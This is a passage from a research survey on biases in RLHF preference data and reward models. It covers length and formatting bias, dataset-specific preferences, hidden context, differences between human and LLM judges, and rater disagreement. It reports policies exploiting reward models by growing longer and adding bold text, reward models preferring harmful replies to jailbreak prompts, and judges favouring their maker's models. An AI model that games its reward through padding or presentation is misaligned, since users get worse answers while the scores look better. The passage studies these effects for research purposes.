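The reward models were not far ahead of a rule that always picks the longer response. The rule's improvement over the 50 per cent accuracy expected by chance was between 44 and 50 per cent of the improvement achieved by the reward model trained on the same labels.

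Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the reward gain from PPO came from length by sorting responses from before and after training into 20-token bands and comparing the average rewards within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. Few WebGPT or Stack responses from before training were as long as those from after it, which makes the comparison less reliable, so the group repeated it with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15 per cent for WebGPT, 57 for Stack and 19 for RLCD. Stack's responses were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to gain reward by getting longer.

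The group also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length:

Reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Policies trained on this formula won about as often as those trained on the preference labels. The judges were simulated raters built from OpenAI models, which may be biased towards long answers. However, length alone can't explain their choices. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the win rates were 48, 57 and 52 per cent, even though on WebGPT and RLCD these responses were longer than those of the length-trained policy. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with description.

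Another test removed pairs until chosen responses were shorter as often as they were longer. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. The Stack reward model's accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but the policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than the starting model and won 57 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, at 0.62.

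The training records suggest why balancing didn't always work. For most pairs, the reward model never learned to give the two responses very different scores. When its prediction was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. The model seems to have learned about length from a small set of easy pairs and learned little from the rest.

Longer responses did not always get higher rewards. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO did not make the policy's responses longer.

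These experiments are from 2023, and later reward models trained on broader mixtures depend less on length. Dong and colleagues compared the lengths and scores of several responses to the same prompt and found an average correlation of 0.19 for UltraRM, the reward model released with UltraFeedback, and 0.06 for their own. They suggest that the difference may be partly due to Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract, whose chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones. Even the older HH-RLHF data rewards more than length. Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model extra measurements alongside the text, and adding length raised its accuracy from 72 to 75 per cent. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 78, and adding a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt raised it to 77. The model could already roughly infer length from the text, so the gain from adding length probably understates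 how much the model uses it.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang and colleagues also studied six features of presentation: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They counted how often each appeared in chosen and rejected responses. To test GPT-4 and several reward models, they took 200 responses with each feature, removed only that feature, and had each model compare the two versions.

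In the table below, the Arena columns give the percentage of responses with each feature. The other columns give the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. FsfairX is the reward model from Dong and colleagues, ArmoRM scores several qualities separately, and Skywork-Critic is a language model trained to compare two responses.

| Feature | Arena, chosen | Arena, rejected | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Skywork-Critic |
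|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61 | 4.54 | 89.5 | 95.5 | 98 | 99.25 |
| List | 38.84 | 31.67 | 75.75 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 88.75 |
| Emoji | 0.73 | 0.62 | 86.75 | 15 | 55 | 97.25 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52 | 15.77 | 80.5 | 28.5 | 34.5 | 77.75 |
| Link | 1.20 | 1.08 | 87.25 | 64.5 | 27 | 75 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30 | 6.45 | 88.75 | 59.5 | 28.5 | 85 |

GPT-4 preferred the version with the feature in every row. For bold text, it chose the bold version in 80 per cent of pairs, called a tie in 19 and chose the plain version in 1. All three reward models also strongly favoured bold text, but their preferences otherwise had little in common. For example, Skywork-Critic almost always preferred the version with emojis, while FsfairX usually preferred the one without.

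The evidence about people is weaker because Zhang and colleagues did not run the controlled test on them. Arena voters chose responses with bold text and lists more often, but those responses were also longer, and better models may use more formatting. The difference was only about a tenth of a percentage point for emojis and links.

Formatting sometimes outweighed content in GPT-4's judgements. In one example, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. After the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. They present only a couple of cases and don't report how often this happened.

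UltraFeedback's labels favour formatting less than GPT-4's other judgements do. Lists appeared in 34.5 per cent of chosen responses and 27.9 per cent of rejected ones, and bold text in 3.2 and 2.6 per cent respectively. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because GPT-4 had to score four aspects of each response before any label was assigned.

Small differences in preference data can grow during training. In a cleaned mixture of public datasets that Zhang and colleagues identify as the training data for the reward model FsfairX, 2.4 per cent of chosen responses and 1.7 per cent of rejected ones contained bold text. FsfairX preferred the bold version in 95.5 per cent of controlled pairs. When Dong and colleagues used FsfairX, their reward model, to train a policy, the share of the policy's responses containing bold text rose from 0.4 to 41.5 per cent. The labels may not be the only cause,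 since FsfairX began as a Llama 3 chat model, and such models already use a lot of bold text and lists.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs preferred bold text in 57.5 per cent of controlled pairs and lists in 51 per cent. They then added pairs whose responses were identical except that the chosen one used bold text or a list. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the training data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for bold text rose to 88 per cent. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5 per cent, and a share of 0.14 per cent raised it to 71.5 per cent.

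So few pairs have such a large effect because the format is the only difference that can explain the label. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, so a reward model should learn a format preference from them less efficiently. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model learns to prefer a format, but not how much ordinary labels favor one.

A policy can exploit such a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected responses containing bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent as n increased, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

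Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that used bold text in 0.4 per cent of its responses and lists in 27 per cent. Training it with DPO on 60,000 prompts at once raised these figures to 4.2 and 44.8 per cent. They also tried iterative DPO, with the same number of prompts split over three rounds. In each round, the reward model labelled new responses from the current policy, so bold text that scored well became more common in the next round's pairs. The resulting model used bold text in 26.9 per cent of responses and lists in 55.6 per cent. PPO, which also learns from the policy's own new responses, reached 22.7 and 46.9 per cent.

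The iteratively trained policy's win rate also rose on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference. Statistically corrected for length, it went from 10.2 to 33.1 per cent. The correction doesn't account for bold text, which also makes GPT-4 more likely to choose an answer, so the higher win rate may overstate the policy's improvement.

### When a longer answer contains more

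Raters may choose longer answers because those answers contain more information. Dong and colleagues give the example of a user asking what gremolata is. A policy trained with ordinary DPO answered in a paragraph. After iterative training, the answer was longer and had a numbered list of ingredients, but it also included the proportions of lemon zest, parsley and garlic. The paragraph left these out, so a cook would have good reason to prefer the longer answer.

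Hu and colleagues try to separate these two effects by splitting the quality of a response z to a prompt x, as a rater sees it, into two parts:

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x)

Desirability is the probability that the rater would accept the response. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response given the prompt, which the group estimates with conditional entropy. It usually grows with length. The win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's response has higher quality than another's. On this account, length affects the win rate mainly through the information it adds.

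The group tested this on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. They changed the writer's instructions to vary desirability while keeping information roughly constant. Responses that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details won well under half of their comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary responses. Ordinary responses pasted three times in a row also won well under half, though they should have won easily if GPT-4 simply favored longer responses.

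With GPT-4 as the judge, asking for concise answers lowered the win rate against ordinary answers to 16 per cent, and asking for detailed answers raised it to 66 per cent. Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people in the technology industry to judge the same comparisons. Concise answers won 11 per cent of these, and detailed answers won 62 per cent. These people knew language models well and may not be typical readers, but they chose concise answers no more often than GPT-4 did.

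Longer answers won more often, but only up to a point. GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 364 words. When the group asked it for answers in set length ranges, those averaging 146 words won 21 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary ones. The win rate rose to 47 per cent at 355 words, 63 per cent at 541 and 71 per cent at 708, then fell to 67 per cent at 913.

Comparing answers of similar length gives another estimate of what preference training adds. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference in the same length range, and used it to test three sizes of Tülu 2 before and after DPO. After DPO, the average answer grew from roughly 190 words to 275.

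| Model | Win-rate gain from DPO, ordinary AlpacaEval | Gain at matched length |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Tülu 2, 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Tülu 2, 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained, far more than the 2 per cent of reward gain that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. However, the first figure is based on win rates judged by GPT-4 and the second on a reward model's scores, and the newer models were also trained on different data.

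The decomposition can accommodate almost any result. When the 913-word answers did worse than the 708-word ones, Hu and colleagues attributed the drop to lower desirability, but they have no separate measure of desirability to confirm it. Conditional entropy also doesn't distinguish true details from false ones. Raters see only the text, so they may reward an answer for looking informative without checking any of it.

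Still, the split explains why the same extra length can be good on one prompt and bad on another. An answer about planning a garden can use several hundred words on soil, light and planting dates. One of Singhal and colleagues' test questions asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate. After PPO, the policy gave the right answer, iron nails and aluminium nails, then added more than a hundred words about glass, paper cups, salt and sand. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

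A reward model that applies one rule about length to every prompt will get some of them wrong. Suppose half the prompts need a long answer and raters pick the longer response 80 per cent of the time, while on the other half they pick it 40 per cent of the time. Overall, the longer response wins 60 per cent of comparisons. A reward model that uses only length fits these data best by scoring the longer response ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher on every prompt. That gap is too small for the first half, and on the second half it favours the wrong response more often than not. A reward model also receives the prompt and could learn when length helps, but the training records from Singhal and colleagues suggest that it may learn the simpler rule instead.

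### Separating length from content

Both accounts predict that chosen responses will usually be longer, so more statistics on average length can't distinguish between them. A better test would compare answers that differ in length but not in content. For example, an editor could expand a 150-word answer to 300 words without adding a fact, an example or a caveat. If raters preferred the longer version, they would be rewarding length itself. If they were evenly split or preferred the shorter one, that would support the information account. The reverse test would compare two answers of equal length, one with more useful facts than the other.

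Hu and colleagues came close to the first test with responses that repeated the same answer three times, which GPT-4 judged unfavorably. But repeating a whole answer looks like a malfunction, and a rater who rejects it might still reward subtler padding. A more careful version could use mathematics problems, because a checker can confirm that both solutions are correct. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026), generate pairs designed to separate content quality from wordiness, and use them to correct reward models that confuse the two.

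Zhang and colleagues have already run the equivalent test for formatting, and found that GPT-4 and several reward models preferred bold text when the words were identical. The evidence is therefore stronger for a bias towards presentation than for a bias towards length itself, at least when a model supplies the labels. Comparisons of ordinary responses don't establish whether human raters have either bias.

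## The view that each dataset rewards its own setting

The third view of preference labels holds that the setting in which people compare responses decides which response wins. Raters may like long or heavily formatted answers in one setting and dislike them in another. Reddit users vote on comments by other people, often while looking for entertainment, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were doing paid work with a chatbot that was supposed to help them. The strong form of this view holds that the datasets share no common preference and that a label from one is poor evidence about any other.

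Differences at each step of making the datasets give some support to this view. Zhang and colleagues, who made Community Alignment, count 115 raters for HH-RLHF, while SHP depends on whoever voted in 18 forums. Zhang's group told its raters to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, whereas Nvidia gave its raters detailed guidelines. The responses also come from very different sources, including Reddit users and Anthropic's own models.

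A feature that helps a response in one dataset and hurts it in another is hard to explain if the datasets share one standard and differ only in how many mistakes their raters make, because random mistakes weaken a preference but don't reverse it.

### Finding features without naming them first

Movva and colleagues looked for such reversals in seven datasets, using a method that doesn't require a list of suspected preferences. The datasets were Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit comments from SHP-2, and the preference mixture used to train Tülu 3, an open model.

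An OpenAI embedding model represents each response as 1,536 numbers, none with a meaning a person could name. The sparse autoencoder takes the difference between response A's numbers and response B's and learns to reconstruct it from only a few features per pair. This limit tends to make each feature represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that A has more of what the feature represents, and a negative value means that B does. The group trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset. Raising the number of features to 128 made more of them redundant and did not improve predictions.

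For each feature, GPT-5 then read five pairs with high values and described what set the two responses apart, repeating this five times with different examples. To check the descriptions, a smaller model read 300 other pairs and marked whether response A, response B or neither fitted each description better. The group kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the correlation was not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset passed, compared with only 4.9 when the group used principal component analysis, an older way of compressing data. The average correlation for the autoencoder's features was 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels.

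The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the feature's effect with length held constant. The win-rate change is the predicted chance of A winning when A has more of the feature minus the chance when B does. For Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text), the change in Arena is +19 percentage points. Because the group randomly swapped A and B, this is a rise from about 40.5 to 59.5 per cent, so the formatted response wins roughly six in ten comparisons against a plainer one of the same length.

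### How much the features explain

To see how much of the labels these features capture, Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked pair in which A won gets a higher prediction for A than a randomly picked pair in which B won. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

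| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

The features explain most of what a reward model can learn from Arena, but less than a third of what it can learn from HH-RLHF. One likely reason is that the features describe the responses without the prompt. In HH-RLHF, whether a refusal is the better reply may depend on the prompt, so no fixed weight on refusals fits every case. Giving a simpler model information about how prompt and response interact raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but raised the average over all datasets by less than 0.01.

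Many raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. These explanations provide a separate check because the method never used them. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted the labels. They found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful for learning what people prefer, though they were judging the descriptions and not the raters' motives.

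### Preferences that change sign

Features from separate autoencoders don't correspond to one another, so the group compared datasets using twelve features general enough to occur in several of them. For 10,000 random pairs from each dataset, a language model marked which response showed more of each feature. The group then ran the same regression, leaving out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of a dataset's pairs.

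| Feature | Helps a response in | Hurts a response in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | PRISM, HH-RLHF |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Of the twelve features in PRISM, an informal tone had the largest negative effect, whereas Arena users strongly favoured it. Movva and colleagues found that preferences in Reddit and Arena generally conflicted with those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. The latter three datasets used paid raters, while visitors to Reddit and Arena came for their own reasons. That fits the idea that setting matters, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

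Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predicted success across the datasets. In Community Alignment, direct and practical suggestions were associated with a 36-point increase in win rate, and prose in place of lists with a 48-point decrease. PRISM is a partial exception on formatting. Answers without lists or steps gained 5 points there, but its answers were only about 50 words long, which left little room for structure. These shared preferences count against the strong form of the view, as does the success of Cui and colleagues' UltraFeedback reward model on other datasets. Datasets seem to reward answers that address the question and are easy to scan, and to differ mainly in the tone and stance they reward.

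The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. For PRISM, the group compared only the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the four responses, which exaggerates differences. For Reddit, it kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser.

Because the effects are correlations, the reason for a reversal is often unclear. A Reddit joke may win votes because it is a good joke, or because nobody in that thread needed advice. Movva's group points out that a reward model can learn the association either way.

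The group left out prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Leaving them out probably makes the datasets look more different than they are overall, since raters on Reddit and in PRISM may well both prefer a correct sum to a wrong one.

### The same instruction with different answers

Some apparent differences in taste come from the responses raters had to choose between. PRISM and Community Alignment are useful to compare because both instructed raters to talk about their values. The match is not exact, because only a third of PRISM's conversations began with that instruction and the two datasets' raters came from different labour markets.

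PRISM's responses differ in tone and engagement, while Community Alignment's differ in content. Movva and colleagues attribute this contrast to how the responses in each dataset were generated. PRISM's models had different rules about sensitive topics such as abortion. In Community Alignment's first turn, three of the four responses came from a request for diverse values, and the fourth was the model's ordinary response.

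Even within PRISM, which preferences can be measured changes during a conversation. After the first turn, Kirk and colleagues drew both responses from the model the participant had rated highest. These responses were more alike in style and content than those in the first turn, and their scores were closer together. The later turns therefore offer little evidence about features on which a single model is consistent, such as whether it gives opinions.

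The experiment that Zhang's group ran on PRISM's prompts suggests that even 21 models don't provide enough variety. The table shows, for each target value, how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its original version after DPO.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
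| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Security | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped produce traditional and security-minded answers but not the other two kinds. Asking a single model for variety helped much more with all four. Someone who trained on PRISM's original responses and saw little change might conclude that its raters had no strong views on tradition, when they had few chances to express any with those responses.

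Deliberate variety can also create misleading preferences. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in win rate, although three quarters of the raters place themselves at the political centre or on the left. One prompt was a request for outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer suggested renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. A reward model might learn to score mentions of sustainability lower even when a user asks about it.

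### What a mixture of datasets rewards

Pooling datasets to train one reward model can combine conflicting preferences. For example, Dong and colleagues' mixture of HH-RLHF and SHP includes labels from both people who disliked jokes and people who liked them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse such conflicts mathematically in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater was or which instruction applied. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of responses equally common, and a reward model that can assign any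 score to any response.

Suppose 60 per cent of a mixture's labels come from forum users, who rank a joke first, a plain answer second and a long, careful answer last. The other 40 per cent come from crowdworkers, who rank the plain answer first, the careful one second and the joke last. The joke wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two. The plain answer wins 40 per cent against the joke and 100 per cent against the careful answer, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model scores the plain answer highest, even though the joke wins 60 per cent of the comparisons between them.

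Without the careful answer, the joke would come first by 60 to 40. The order of two responses in a mixed dataset can therefore depend on which other responses are included. Borda count also ignores how strongly each group feels, so the result would be the same if the crowdworkers found the joke offensive.

HH-RLHF provides a practical test because annotators followed different instructions for each of its two parts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They tested the models on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

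| Training data | Scores the harmful reply higher on jailbreaks | Matches human choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness part | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness part | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to recognise helpful replies, but it still preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreaks. The two instructions don't have to conflict on every prompt, because a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn to treat openly harmful requests differently. Jailbreaks often disguise the request, which makes it harder to tell which part's preferences should apply.

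The group also trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this to detect conflicting standards even without knowing which instruction each rater followed.

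### When prompts and raters change together

Even when we know which instruction applied to each label, HH-RLHF has no examples of the raters who judged harmlessness judging an ordinary request for help, because they all wrote prompts meant to provoke harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this confounding because one hidden factor affects both the prompt and the label.

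The researchers used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan's group had added artificial labels, so that each part also had judgements under the other part's instruction. Their reward models received the instruction as an input. When the training data paired each instruction only with its usual prompts, as in the original dataset, accuracy was high on similar pairs but just under 55 per cent on swapped pairs, in which prompts came with the other part's instruction. Accuracy on swapped pairs rose as the researchers added more of them to the training data. Changing the architecture so that the model relied less on the type of prompt also helped, but only when the training data included some swapped pairs.

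The comparison across five datasets has the same weakness. Reddit's prompts are forum posts, while PRISM asked many participants to raise a controversial topic. The same person might enjoy a joke under a post about cooking and dislike one in an answer about abortion. The reversals show that a reward model trained on one dataset may be wrong about another, but they don't show whether the raters or the prompts are responsible. Raters and prompts can also be confounded within a single dataset if the raters write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also like technical answers, so it's hard for a reward model to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the reader.

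### People and AI models judging the same pairs

Researchers have avoided this problem by having people and language models judge the same pairs. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, covering ten kinds of conversation and a set of unsafe requests. They kept the site visitors' votes and asked 32 language models which response better addressed the query. They also had GPT-4 Turbo rate every response on properties such as friendliness, clarity and errors. From these ratings, they estimated how often a response would win if it did better on one property and equally well on the rest.

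People would choose the response with fewer severe errors 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo would choose it 76 per cent of the time. For moderate errors, the figures were 52 and 58 per cent, and minor errors made almost no difference to either. The effect may be larger for GPT-4 Turbo partly because it also labelled the errors. If it labelled a correct statement as false, it would probably make the same mistake when choosing a response. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85 per cent of the errors it had found.

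Preferences also varied with the kind of conversation. When users asked for advice, people most favoured responses that were informative, long and well formatted, while GPT-4 Turbo most favoured responses that were clear and free of severe errors. When users expressed an opinion, people most favoured responses that supported it. When a query contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4 Turbo most favoured responses that corrected it, but people cared little about this. For creative writing, people and GPT-4 Turbo had the same top three preferences: novelty, no severe errors, and keeping to the user's constraints.

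Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, repeated the comparison with newer models and without a fixed list of properties. They applied the sparse-autoencoder method to 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. Each model agreed with the human label on 68 to 71 per cent of pairs and with the other models on about 82 per cent.

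These rates alone don't prove a difference in taste. If all the judges had the same standard and made independent mistakes, models that were right 90 per cent of the time would agree with each other in 82 per cent of pairs. People who were right 75 per cent of the time would agree with the models in 70 per cent (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). The rates are therefore consistent with the view that labels measure quality with some error, provided the models don't share habits.

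As with the datasets, a change of sign is better evidence than a difference of degree. Wedgwood and colleagues found such a change. All three models favoured responses that stress concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people disfavoured these responses. Most other differences were of degree. GPT-5.1 and Claude favoured answers that fulfilled harmful requests about 6 points less than people did. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did.

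The group's results for Reddit look more dramatic but are harder to trust. On posts seeking legal or academic advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with the votes only about 30 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute this to taste, reporting for instance that Reddit users favour short, informal comments on academic questions. But Dong and colleagues found that the chosen comments in SHP were almost twice as long as the rejected ones, and Movva's group found that long, detailed explanations did well on Reddit. Reversed labels in the prepared data would explain both the low agreement and the apparent preference for short comments, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

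### What this implies for UltraFeedback

Neither comparison used UltraFeedback, and both had raters simply choose between two responses. UltraFeedback's rater was an earlier version of GPT-4, and its written criteria probably made it more sensitive to errors. Compared with Arena votes, UltraFeedback's labels should penalise serious mistakes more and reward agreement with the user less. The difference may be small on typical prompts, since GPT-4 agreed with Cui and colleagues' three student judges about as often as the students agreed with one another.

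Even when a dataset has written criteria, a reward model may not learn each one separately. In UltraFeedback, the scores for truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63, so a response that does well on one usually does well on the other. To test the effect of this correlation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created labels that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on subsets of UltraFeedback with different correlations between the two scores, then tested them on pairs where one score tended to be high when the other was low.

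With uncorrelated training data, accuracy was 69.3 per cent on similar pairs and 64.5 per cent on these harder ones. At a correlation of 0.6, close to that of the full dataset, accuracy was 67.8 and 59.7 per cent. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore be less accurate when the two qualities conflict, as when a user asks for a one-sentence summary and the model must compare an accurate page with a single sentence that contains a mistake.

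## The view that raters want different things

Reddit users and Anthropic's crowdworkers judged different prompts for different reasons, so they might have agreed if they had seen the same pairs. The fourth view of preference labels is that people disagree even when the prompt, responses and instructions are identical, and that this disagreement is information about the raters rather than error.

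In one public preference pair, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word numbered list of considerations, and the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal taste. A rater with no idea what to buy may want the list, while one who expected a quick opinion may find it tiresome. Neither has misread anything, and careful review wouldn't change their minds. A developer who treats the less popular choice as label noise and reverses it trains the policy to favor one of these people over the other.

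*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal if the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes both in one statistical model, in which a label depends on the rater's interpretation of the item and on errors in recording that interpretation. Treating labels as measures of quality with some error amounts to assuming that all raters interpret an item the same way.

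### What raters disagree about

Datasets often publish one combined label per pair even when several people rated it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained and released the individual labels behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could prefer a response strongly or slightly or call a tie. For HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately, and the paper inferred preferences from the differences in score. The paper used about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, including those that Nvidia had dropped because raters disagreed too much.

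The group counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had a strong preference. That was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160 per cent.

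| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
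| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Underspecified prompts and response style contributed to over three quarters of the disagreements. Raters tend to choose longer answers, but length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so raters may still differ a good deal over how much detail they want. MultiPref probably has so many more disputes about refusals because it takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

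The researchers inferred these causes from the text, and the raters didn't confirm them. They also classified only the pairs that divided raters. Pairs that raters agree on often differ in length too, so finding a length difference in 38 per cent of divided pairs doesn't prove that length divided the raters. A careless vote for the shorter response would also look the same as a considered preference for brevity.

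### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model could in principle represent a split among raters, because under the Bradley-Terry model an even split corresponds to a score gap of zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the majority-label model gave the chosen response an average winning probability of 0.79. Training on every label lowered that to 0.67, but both models still scored pairs that divided raters much like pairs on which they agreed.

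The group then tested whether a small score gap could at least help identify strongly divided pairs. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting individual labels and its AUC for finding divided pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
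| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

An AUC below 0.5 means divided pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than the rest. The last two models predict a range of scores for each response. One of them, the mean-and-variance model, learns to match the shares of raters who strongly preferred each response, slightly preferred it or called a tie. It predicts labels as well as the Bradley-Terry models do and is somewhat better at identifying pairs that divided raters, though an AUC of about 0.6 is still weak.

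Language models used as judges were about as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of divided pairs and 73.1 per cent of pairs where people agreed. AI feedback may therefore record a clear winner on questions that divide people. It can also favour one reasonable way of responding over another. When a prompt was ambiguous, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify.

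### Agreement by domain

If disagreement reflects taste, it should be more common in requests for advice than in mathematics. Testing this would require agreement rates for each domain, measured among comparable raters before any filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference comes closest to providing them, but Wang and colleagues calculated its rates after filtering out disagreement. If five raters split three to two, and all three in the majority chose "better", the filter keeps those three ratings and discards the other two, so the raters appear unanimous.

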